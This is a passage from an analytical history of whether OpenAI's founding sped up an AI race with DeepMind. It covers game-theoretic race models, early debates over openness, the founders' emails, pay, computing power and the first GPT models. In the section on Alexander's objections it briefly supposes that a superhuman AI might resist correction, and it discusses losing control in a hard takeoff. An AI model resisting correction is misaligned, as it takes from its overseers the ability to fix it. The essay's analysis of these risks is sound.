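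If the newcomer instead takes all its staff from the established laboratory, that laboratory's chance falls to 4 percent. The total is again 5 percent, and the average wait is again 20 years. Displacement is complete, so the newcomer does not change the expected date, though there are now two competitors.

The result depends on what everyone else does. If the established laboratory makes up half its loss by hiring people from outside the field, the total is 5.5 percent and the wait is about 18 years. If having a rival spurs it to work hard enough to raise its own chance to 6 percent, the total is 7 percent and the wait is about 14 years. The established laboratory's reaction then contributes as much as the newcomer's own research. If other companies already had a combined 5 percent chance, the total would start at 10 percent, and a newcomer that added 1 percentage point would save less than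 a year.

The example treats each year as a fresh draw in a lottery. Nothing a laboratory learned last year improves its chances, so it can't have a lead. This may be a fair description of waiting for a key idea, which Sutskever thought the field lacked in 2016, but it describes steady progress poorly. Gilbert also covers races in which experience accumulates. In some, companies compete fiercely when they are close, but a company that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader carries on as if it had no rivals. In others, the leader relaxes and the company behind spends more to catch up. If AI resembles the races in which distant rivals don't matter, OpenAI may have had no effect on DeepMind's pace while OpenAI was small and a large effect after it caught up.

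Google's ownership of the established laboratory may also matter. A monopolist that invents something better loses profits from what it already sells, so it gains less from the invention than a newcomer would. Gilbert credits this point to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Google earned its money from search advertising, which a much better AI might replace, so it might have moved slowly on its own. But Gilbert also describes cases in which a monopolist spends heavily on research to keep newcomers out, and he doesn't think one model fits every industry.

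### What newer models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, treats speed and caution as one decision. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by neglecting safety. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to finish first. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers the payoff for both.

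Suppose finishing first is worth 10, finishing second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone wins three times in four. If both go at the normal pace, each can expect 6. Suppose also that both countries lose 1 if either or both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone can then expect 7 and leaves the other with 3, while if both accelerate, each can expect 5. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If the shared loss is 3 instead, a country that accelerates alone can expect only 5, so neither has a reason to go first. But each will still accelerate if it expects the other to, because it would get 3 instead of 1. To keep to the normal pace, the countries then need trust and some way to check on each other.

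The prisoner's dilemma arises when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, where A and B are the values of finishing first and second, x is the chance that a careful country beats one that accelerates, and c is the shared loss. The same condition can apply to laboratories, with some caution. OpenAI's founders thought that finishing second to DeepMind might mean living under an "AGI dictatorship." That belief makes B very low, which gives anyone who holds it a strong reason to hurry, whether or not it is true.

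Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely in any one round, provided the normal pace gives countries higher payoffs in the meantime. AGI looked distant in 2015, which should have made restraint easier. But companies already selling speech recognition and image search had little reason to think slower research would be more profitable.

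These models begin with two competitors, so they are better at explaining why a race is hard to stop than what happens when a second laboratory appears. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of this kind, calls two equal players the standard assumption and acknowledges that the real race may have more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result closer to OpenAI's case. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that when an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more companies, it puts more of those resources into speed. If so, a new laboratory that only hires staff away from its rival may still make matters worse, because the same people will spend less of their time on safety.

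Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that a longer lead is always safer, but Stafford and Trager (2022) found that when the rewards are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In their model, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard must stay close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. This gives some support to the idea of a counterweight, provided it agrees to hold back.

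Ignorance may not be safer either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slow pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this problem by letting companies see what their rivals have developed internally only after a delay. The 2013 result differs because Armstrong and colleagues gave teams a single choice with no chance to make a deal, so knowledge could only intensify the competition. Companies that have agreed to go slowly, by contrast, need to know whether the others are cheating.

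*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experimental game in which a player's position in the race and an opponent's behavior both affected how safely the player acted. This would make a newcomer particularly worrying if it starts far behind. But the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data, not by testing preregistered predictions. Every version of the game also included a rival, so they could not compare behavior with and without a race.

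### Alexander's objection to openness

Most of OpenAI's early critics objected to its plan to give its research away, a narrower complaint than the race models suggest. Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* within a week of the launch. He had hoped that a careful researcher, Dr. Good, would beat a hasty one, Dr. Amoral, because the best researchers would understand the danger and join her. Publishing, he argued, would remove that advantage. If Dr. Good published a way to build a superintelligence, Dr. Amoral could switch his machine on while she was still testing hers, so the most careless person in the world would decide how fast AI progressed.

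How much this matters depends partly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, progress is gradual and many groups have similar AIs at any one time, while in a hard takeoff progress is sudden. Alexander imagined a hard takeoff in which an AI was as smart as a cow on January 1 and was building a ring around the sun by February 1.

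He thought a hard takeoff was plausible because something like it had happened before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, and only tens of thousands of years more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suspected that a few basic principles of intelligence were hard to find, but that once researchers found them, they could make machines much smarter mostly by making them bigger. In that case Altman's many balanced AIs would never exist, because people would lose control of events soon after the first useful AI appeared.

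Alexander's other concern was control. Researchers would need time to test an AI while it was still weak and make sure it would stay safe as it became superhuman, when it would have many more ways to cause trouble and might resist correction. Publishing the program would lose them that time. He accepted that openness would help if takeoff were slow and AI easy to control, because it would stop anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only one. But he didn't think the danger of such a monopoly justified the risk of openness. He wrote that governments can break up monopolies, and that Apple and Google had overtaken Microsoft when people feared it would control the internet.

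None of this is an objection to a second laboratory. At the end of the post, Alexander reported that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up and several teams were moving faster than anyone had expected. He thought OpenAI might be "an act of desperation," a gamble by Dr. Good to get ahead and leave room for some safety research. His informants were anonymous, but he wrote this days after the launch, too early for OpenAI to have caused much of what they described. If they were right, the plan he recalled in 2023, to leave DeepMind alone in the lead, had already failed.

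### Hibbard's defense of transparency

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that a hard takeoff was unlikely. The first human-level AI, he reasoned, would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and the winner of the race would already be using them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden leap. The AI would also have to learn by interacting with the world, which takes time. For the same reasons, he thought a large project would be hard to keep secret, and governments could find and stop it if the public demanded openness.

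Hibbard then asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. He cited Volkswagen, which had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. He most feared AI that subtly persuaded people during ordinary conversation on behalf of paying clients, and he thought people could resist this only if they knew what the AI was for. Nothing in Alexander's argument answers this objection, because he assumed that Dr. Good was good and that everyone could tell.

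But Hibbard also disagreed with the founders. He expected a few large AIs rather than many equal ones, because intelligence would earn money that could buy more intelligence. If only a few institutions can afford to run advanced AI, publishing the code empowers fewer Dr. Amorals than Alexander feared and fewer ordinary people than Altman promised. Hibbard wanted openness so that the public could watch the institutions that owned AI. OpenAI could have served that purpose by disclosing its plans and its uses of AI, without releasing everything it built.

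### The email of January 2, 2016

Alexander's post reached OpenAI's founders quickly. On January 2, 2016, Musk received a message about his interviews on open-sourcing AI from someone whose name is blacked out in the released copy. The sender said that openness was not a "panacea" for safety and might "increase the risk to the world," linked to the post, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes.

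Sutskever replied within the hour and did not dispute the argument. He wrote that in a hard takeoff, if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science." He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short term and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes." Musk agreed, answering "Yup."

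Sutskever's plan was safer than Altman's public promise to share everything, but it required OpenAI to recognize when it was getting close to AGI. That would be hardest in a hard takeoff, the case the plan was meant for, because there would be little warning. Until then, Sutskever wanted to publish because researchers like to publish and OpenAI needed to recruit them from Google and DeepMind, not because publishing would improve safety or distribute power. Neither he nor the anonymous writer discussed whether the world needed another laboratory.

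### Bostrom on early and late openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had helped write *Racing to the Precipice*, examined openness at greater length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which circulated in 2016 and appeared in a journal in 2017. He thanked DeepMind's three founders, among many others, for their help. He distinguished the control problem, his name for the alignment problem, from the political problem of ensuring that the people who own AI use it for the common good.

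Bostrom thought that openness would probably speed up AI development, but that this mattered relatively little because slightly more openness would bring advanced AI only modestly closer. He also pointed out that earlier arrival has benefits, since almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year and a superintelligence might save many of those people. Someone who gives priority to people alive today could therefore welcome some acceleration, while someone who cares equally about future generations would worry more about the risk of existential catastrophe.

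He was more concerned that openness would narrow the gaps between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. For example, a team that needs six months to install and test controls after finishing the rest of its AI may lose its lead if its rivals are less than six months behind. It may also lose its lead if the controls make its AI run a hundred times slower. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include at least one that will go ahead without controls.

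On the political problem, Bostrom agreed with Musk that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize AI. But he doubted that having many AIs would keep people safe. He noted that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. AIs that different laboratories built from the same published code might also share the same flaw. Openness could even help a small group take over, because if the last missing piece were an idea rather than more hardware, anyone who had read everyone else's work might find it.

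Bostrom's case against openness was mainly about the final stages of AI development. If advanced AI was still far off, he wrote, whatever laboratories published now would probably have spread anyway by the time it mattered. This supports Sutskever's plan to publish early and stop later. But Sutskever did not mention that planning to stop also weakens openness as a check on concentrated power. A laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing anything, so its early openness does little to prevent a later monopoly.

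Some kinds of openness avoid this tradeoff. Bostrom thought laboratories should share their safety methods, goals and governance, which would build trust and give rivals less reason to hurry. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) suggested that developers might publish the part of a program that states what an AI is trying to achieve but withhold the part that works out how to achieve it. Outsiders could then check the AI's goals without being able to run it.

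### Hoffman's objection to a second laboratory

Almost none of Alexander's and Bostrom's objections would apply to a laboratory that kept all its research secret. The main objection in Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) still would, because Hoffman thought OpenAI's very existence was harmful, though he also disliked its openness.

Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were largely not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI was doing harm by drawing money and attention away from groups that were, such as MIRI. His main example was a grant from Open Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and makes grants. It had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, in return for a board seat for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By Hoffman's account, the grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, the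 Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined.

Hoffman wrote that Open Philanthropy did not think OpenAI was short of money, but believed that Karnofsky could be a good influence there. This is a critic's summary, but the reasoning makes sense, since OpenAI already existed in 2017 and refusing the grant would not have closed it. Someone could regret OpenAI's founding in 2015 and still want a seat on its board, so the grant is weak evidence that the donors approved of the founding. The grant also had drawbacks, because it took up some of Karnofsky's time for AI safety and made OpenAI look more like the natural home for such work.

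Hoffman's other possibility was that the two laboratories were making progress toward superintelligence. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead, he wrote, and could have taken its time if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. Now it had a close competitor, and a race would make DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone. Both laboratories might care about safety and still rush, because each would trust itself more than the other. One might skip some precautions to stop its rival from releasing a dangerous AI first, and the rival might notice and do the same.

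As Hoffman acknowledged, the argument depends on a fast takeoff, because gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes. One reader, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, replied that existing systems struggled even to understand language and were far from being able to improve themselves. The reader expected developers to become more careful as they got closer. If so, OpenAI's arrival did little immediate harm, but this doesn't answer Hoffman's worry that two careful laboratories might still distrust each other at the end of the race.

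Hoffman admitted that OpenAI employed people who took safety seriously, including Christiano, a former housemate of his who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei and others. But he could not see why their safety work belonged in the same organization as research to make AI more capable. He had asked many people who worried about AI risk, and none would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. Many of them had friends at OpenAI, which makes their agreement striking, but they already shared most of Hoffman's assumptions.

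One of those assumptions was that DeepMind's lead would have lasted. Hoffman called OpenAI a credible close competitor less than two years after its founding. If a new nonprofit could catch up that quickly, the lead was never very secure, and Facebook or another rich company might have closed it instead. Hoffman could reply that few others wanted to build AGI, and that OpenAI had attracted people whom another company could not. Deciding between these views requires knowing whom OpenAI hired and what they would otherwise have done.

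## Hiring, publishing and computing power while OpenAI was small (2015 to 2018)

OpenAI started with about ten people. Sutskever had been a senior researcher at Google, but most of the other researchers, including Andrej Karpathy, Diederik Kingma, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, were finishing doctorates. Few of them would have left AI if OpenAI had not existed. DeepMind had offered Schulman a job, and Facebook had made Zaremba a large verbal offer. OpenAI probably kept several of these younger researchers from joining rivals.

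### Counteroffers and pay

On December 11, 2015, two hours before OpenAI was publicly announced, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day. He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at the field's main annual conference, and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Forty-five minutes after his first message, Altman reported that Sutskever had given his word.

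Altman was passing on a rumor, and the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain no offer from DeepMind. But Google, DeepMind's owner, offered Sutskever $6 million a year, which he turned down, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

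On February 21, 2016, Brockman asked Musk how much to pay the next recruits and shared what he knew about competitors' pay. DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 a year in total, and Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000. Facebook's verbal offer to Zaremba was about $1.25 million a year. Andrew Tulloch, whom OpenAI was courting, earned $800,000 at Facebook. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best researcher at Google Brain, earned $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. Apple, which Brockman called "a bit desperate," was offering $550,000 in cash. OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000.

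Brockman got these figures secondhand, but they suggest that pay had risen before OpenAI could have had much effect on it. Tulloch and Goodfellow were already earning these amounts, and much of Tulloch's pay was stock that Facebook had presumably granted earlier. OpenAI paid less than most of its rivals and relied on its mission to attract researchers. Google's bid for Sutskever shows that OpenAI still pushed some pay up, because companies had to compete with one more employer to keep their researchers.

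Paying the same researchers more doesn't produce more research. Higher pay may bring AGI closer over several years if it persuades students to enter the field, but OpenAI was a small part of the demand for researchers. It had 55 employees in July 2017, and DeepMind alone added about 350 people that year.

It is harder to judge whether researchers achieved more at OpenAI than they would have elsewhere. In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a list of the eight recent breakthroughs that practitioners most admired, and none came from OpenAI. People who now worked there had made three of them, but earlier, at Google or as graduate students. Brockman was defending OpenAI's record to its main funder, so he had no reason to leave out its work. He also counted two major demonstrations from the previous five years, and one was OpenAI's, a program that had beaten top professionals at a one-on-one version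 of the video game Dota 2. The other was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games.

Brockman's list suggests that until 2018 OpenAI's hiring mostly relocated work that would have happened anyway, though two years is a short time in which to judge a new laboratory. Some of the relocation was also temporary. Goodfellow joined OpenAI in 2016 and was back at Google by the time Brockman wrote.

### What OpenAI gave away

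OpenAI's best-known early releases were tools for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behavior to earn more. Gym, released in April 2016, was a collection of test environments, such as old Atari games and simulated robots, that all connected to a learning program in the same way, so researchers could run one algorithm on many tasks and compare their results with other people's. Baselines, released in May 2017, was a set of carefully tested code for known algorithms. Small mistakes in such code can spoil an experiment without anyone noticing, so a reliable version saves time. The first algorithm in the set was DeepMind's method for playing Atari games.

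In July 2017 OpenAI released Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman had developed with four colleagues. It addressed a common failure in reinforcement learning. A program that changes its behavior too much after a few lucky attempts can lose skills it has already learned. PPO limits how much the program gains from any one change. For each action, the program tries to maximize the smaller of two quantities:

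- r × A
- r × A, with r held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and ε is a small number, often 0.2. Suppose a simulated robot jumps with probability 0.10 in some situation, and jumping works better than expected. The program gains from raising the probability to 0.12, but not from raising it further. If jumping works worse than expected, the program gains from lowering the probability to 0.08, but not from lowering it further. The program then collects new experience and repeats the process. An earlier algorithm of Schulman's had the same aim but needed more complicated calculations.

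On July 20, 2017, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had "directly used one of our algorithms" for its parkour results, in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles. He was referring to an older version of PPO, and wrote that DeepMind said so explicitly in its technical papers. Sutskever was reporting to a funder and had reason to exaggerate, but the papers were public and a false claim would have been easy to catch. If he was right, OpenAI's research was helping DeepMind, the laboratory OpenAI existed to counterbalance.

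The help may not have brought AGI any closer. Schulman had worked on the earlier algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, before OpenAI existed, and DeepMind had tried to hire him. If he had accepted, he might well have developed PPO there. Other laboratories would probably still have learned of it, because DeepMind also published a great deal. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng* puts the total at more than 100 peer-reviewed papers. OpenAI made more of a difference with its tools, because companies and universities get little credit for tidying up other people's code and so have less reason to do it. Gym and Baselines probably saved many researchers some time, though mostly on games and simulated robots.

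Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, Musk's car company, raised a different problem with publishing in an email to Musk on January 31, 2018. He wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and that if it kept publishing anyway, it "might in fact be making things worse," because Google could copy any advance almost at once and use it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right."

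Bostrom had argued that openness narrows the gaps between developers by giving everyone the same algorithms. Karpathy thought an algorithm was "inert" without scale, and Google had far more computers than anyone else, so openness could also help the richest developer most. If he was right, OpenAI's early publishing may have slightly strengthened Google's position, nearly the opposite of what the founders intended. Karpathy wanted Musk to attach OpenAI to Tesla, so he had an interest in making this argument, but he also knew OpenAI's research firsthand.

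OpenAI's openness may also have influenced what DeepMind released. In December 2016, DeepMind made public DeepMind Lab, its three-dimensional world for training AI, in the same week that OpenAI released Universe, a larger successor to Gym. The timing is weak evidence of rivalry, because the field's main conference was that week and laboratories often announce things there.

### From ideas to hardware

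In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that "top people" produced them. He considered large computer clusters useful but less important. On this view, a small laboratory with excellent staff could compete with Google.

OpenAI wanted cheap computing, and in September 2016 Microsoft proposed to supply $60 million worth over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would also test Microsoft's software for training neural networks and "evangelize" it to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous. Within four days Microsoft had dropped the requirement to promote its software and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time. Musk's aide Sam Teller put this version of the deal at $50 million. Microsoft, which had lost the auction for Hinton's company in 2012, wanted to attract developers to its cloud service. Without OpenAI, it might have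 offered discounts to other researchers for the same reason, but OpenAI's founding gave it an AGI laboratory to support.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about hardware. He told Musk that a laboratory can use computers to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he attributed 95 percent of progress to big experiments. Until recently, he said, nobody could spread a single experiment efficiently across many machines, so Google's larger clusters let it run more experiments than a university could, but not much bigger ones. Now researchers could combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training neural networks, and run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

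A month later he added that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If training takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. The largest model that a laboratory can train in about a week therefore limits what it can discover. Someone with 100 times the hardware can look for ideas in models that nobody else can try.

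Sutskever also estimated what OpenAI's rivals had. The last column compares each figure with OpenAI's own.

| Laboratory | GPUs, July 2017 | Multiple of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 600 | 1 |
| DeepMind | 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo | about 8 for AlphaGo alone |
| Facebook | 15,000 to 20,000 | 25 to 33 |
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | about 167 |

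OpenAI had about 11 GPUs for each of its 55 employees. Sutskever had worked at Google until 2015, so his guesses about its computers were better informed than most, but neither Google nor Facebook had confirmed his figures. He was also asking for money, and high estimates of rivals' computing power helped his case. His other predictions were too hopeful. He expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by September 2017, which OpenAI managed in October 2019, and he thought robotics would be "completely solved" within three years.

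He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Donations could cover that. The Open Philanthropy grant that Hoffman had criticized was $30 million, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. That would buy the cluster and run it for a year, with about $12 million left over. But Sutskever expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years, and thought OpenAI's spending would have to grow exponentially to keep up. He believed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, and OpenAI later published that statement. Ten billion dollars is more than 800 times the price of the 5,000 GPUs and ten times what OpenAI's backers had pledged at its launch.

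Brockman and Sutskever began looking for investors, and in August 2017 they were discussing a first round of $200 million to $1 billion. They thought a data center alone would cost $100 million. These plans led to the dispute over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. In January 2018, Brockman proposed expanding OpenAI from about 100 people at the end of that year to 900 two years later. He wrote that there was an appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments.

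The founders drew this conclusion partly by watching their competitors. Sutskever's examples of larger experiments were a Google project that used about 100 times the usual computing power to design an image classifier, and a Facebook method for training one model on 256 GPUs. Both companies would have learned the value of scale without OpenAI. But the need for scale meant that OpenAI could not balance Google as a nonprofit funded by donations, and would have to start spending like the companies it was meant to restrain.

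### Whether DeepMind and Google changed pace

The clearest sign of urgency comes from OpenAI itself. On February 19, 2016, Musk told its leaders to "imbue the company with a high sense of urgency" and said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. He wanted a significant result within six to nine months to show that OpenAI was "for real." Three days later, when Brockman asked about pay, Musk told him to offer more because OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" if it failed to hire the best people in the world.

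This fits part of the definition of a race, since fear of losing led Musk to press for speed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI took less care. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI should put more effort into safety and refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race," because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI was far behind at the time, so these good intentions required little sacrifice.

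There is much less evidence of fear at DeepMind. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Hassabis as focused less on dominating AI than on curing diseases and making scientific discoveries. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016) on February 24, 2016, two days after Musk's email about pay, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo program and said it had about 200 research scientists and engineers. He said it had joined Google in 2014 "to accelerate our mission." DeepMind was therefore trying to move faster almost two years before OpenAI existed, which makes it harder to believe that Hassabis would have worked slowly if left alone, though he may still have planned to slow down at the end.

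DeepMind's filed accounts are a way to check what it did. The figures for 2015 and 2016 come mainly from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, and those for 2017 and 2018 come from Lanxon (2019), *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*. Employee numbers are from Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*.

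| Year | Employees in December | Staff costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | | £44.2 million | £54 million |
| 2016 | about 350 | £104.7 million | £123.5 million |
| 2017 | about 700 | about £200 million | £302.2 million |
| 2018 | | £398 million | £470.2 million |

DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in 2016, OpenAI's first full year. Some of the increase may have been a response to OpenAI, such as counteroffers. But the category in the 2016 accounts also includes travel, office equipment and software, and costs roughly doubled again in each of the next two years. In 2017 they grew about as fast as the number of employees, so pay per person probably changed little that year.

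Employee counts are mixed evidence on whether DeepMind grew faster after OpenAI was founded. According to a DeepMind job listing from December 2016, the company had grown from 70 to more than 350 people in two and a half years, doubling about every 13 months. It doubled again in the following year, so its growth rate hardly changed. Hassabis, however, remembered about 100 employees at the time of the sale in January 2014. Starting from his number, DeepMind doubled about every 19 months until the end of 2016 and then sped up. Even that would fit poorly with OpenAI's founding as the cause, because the faster growth began a year after it.

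DeepMind had other reasons to grow. It was building a health-care division, and all its revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet made a profit of about $19 billion that year and could easily afford DeepMind's losses, which Quartz described as small by comparison.

Mallaby's history of DeepMind gives little sign that the company's leaders felt threatened by OpenAI in these years. Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence," according to a passage quoted in *Book review* on LessWrong. The reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while around 2019 because it underestimated the gains from scale. A laboratory in a hurry to beat OpenAI would probably have copied its methods sooner. The reviewer also describes tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and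 calls Pichai "a bit myopic" about AI's potential.

Hassabis may also have responded to OpenAI by creating the Partnership on AI, a group through which large technology companies discuss the responsible use of AI. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that Hassabis had originally created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder." Brockman was a rival guessing at motives, but if he was right, one of DeepMind's first reactions to competition was to organize cooperation, which the race models from the previous section don't predict.

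Musk didn't believe that OpenAI was putting pressure on anyone. In January 2018 he wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." After leaving its board, he wrote in an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google" and would only fall further behind. Musk wanted control of OpenAI and had reason to disparage it. But if he was even roughly right, Hoffman was wrong to call OpenAI a close competitor in 2017, and DeepMind still had most of its lead.

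### AlphaGo, Google's chips and the transformer

OpenAI played no part in the most important advances of these years. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion in October 2015, two months before OpenAI's launch. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, experts thought this had come ten years early. Musk wrote that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress" only a few weeks after it announced the first victory, so AlphaGo probably contributed to his alarm.

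Google was also already making its own AI chips, called tensor processing units. It revealed them in May 2016 and said they had been running in its data centers for more than a year. OpenAI's founders compared their hardware plans with these chips. In July 2017 Sutskever hoped that a new design would put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google," and he wanted exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras to get ahead of Google. In both cases OpenAI was responding to competition from Google.

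The transformer, a design for neural networks that handle sequences such as sentences, mattered most for what came later. Eight researchers working at Google described it in *Attention Is All You Need*, which they posted on June 12, 2017, the same day that Sutskever sent Musk his first note on computing power. Earlier networks usually read a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the one before. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once and calculates how much each should affect the meaning of the rest. Many processors can therefore share the work, which suits the large experiments Sutskever had in mind.

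The transformer came from a relatively small experiment, though. Google's researchers trained their best version for translation in three and a half days on eight GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. Seven months later, Brockman left the transformer off his list of breakthroughs, so he probably had not yet realized how much it would matter. That June, OpenAI's researchers used it to build their first GPT language model.

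## Large language models and the charge of starting a race (2018 to 2022)

Most of what OpenAI did before 2018 would probably have happened somewhere else. This is harder to argue for its language models, because Google and DeepMind had the money and hardware to build them first and did not.

A language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. Its error on that token, which researchers call the loss, is −log₂(0.25), or 2 bits. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1 bit. Training repeats this for billions of tokens, adjusting the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right tokens slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains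 the right next token, so almost any text on the web can serve as training data.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, explains why this might produce more than fluent prose. As its loss falls, a model first learns the frequency of letters, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. After that, the gains are tiny and harder to achieve. Always using the right pronoun for a woman named Janelle, rather than guessing between "he" and "she," lowers a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the wrong guesses. To predict that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, a model needs something like knowledge of freezers. Branwen had long found this argument hard to believe, despite seeing little wrong with it. A perfect predictor would have to know a great deal, but the necessary network might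 have been far too large to build.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

In June 2018 Alec Radford and three colleagues at OpenAI, including Sutskever, published the first GPT model, which had 117 million parameters in 12 layers. They trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little more on labeled examples of each task, such as answering questions about a passage. It beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tasks. Most researchers were still designing a separate network for each task, and few expected a general-purpose predictor to do better.

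Others were close behind, however. Google researchers had tried a similar two-stage method in 2015, and two other groups published successful versions in early 2018. That October, Google released BERT, which had 340 million parameters and outperformed GPT-1. BERT learns by filling in words hidden in the middle of a passage, so it is good at analyzing text but poorly suited to writing it. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, credits BERT with the "gold rush" toward larger language models that followed. Google's team made one version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two, so they had read OpenAI's paper closely. But given its earlier work, Google would probably have built something like BERT soon even without GPT-1.

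GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was a bigger departure. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. This time the researchers skipped the second stage of training. To get a summary, they typed "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. The summaries were crude, and specialized systems were better at most tasks. But GPT-2 showed that a single model could attempt many tasks without any change to its parameters, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, and that larger versions performed better.

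OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 until November 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. This was the first prominent example of OpenAI becoming less open, as Sutskever had planned in 2016. Withholding the model did little to slow competitors, because OpenAI had published the method. By August 2019, the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters.

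### The scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published measurements of many language models that differed in size, training data and compute. As each of these grew, loss fall along a smooth curve that they could write as a simple formula. These regularities are called scaling laws. For compute, the version that Branwen takes from OpenAI's later work on GPT-3 is:

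L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

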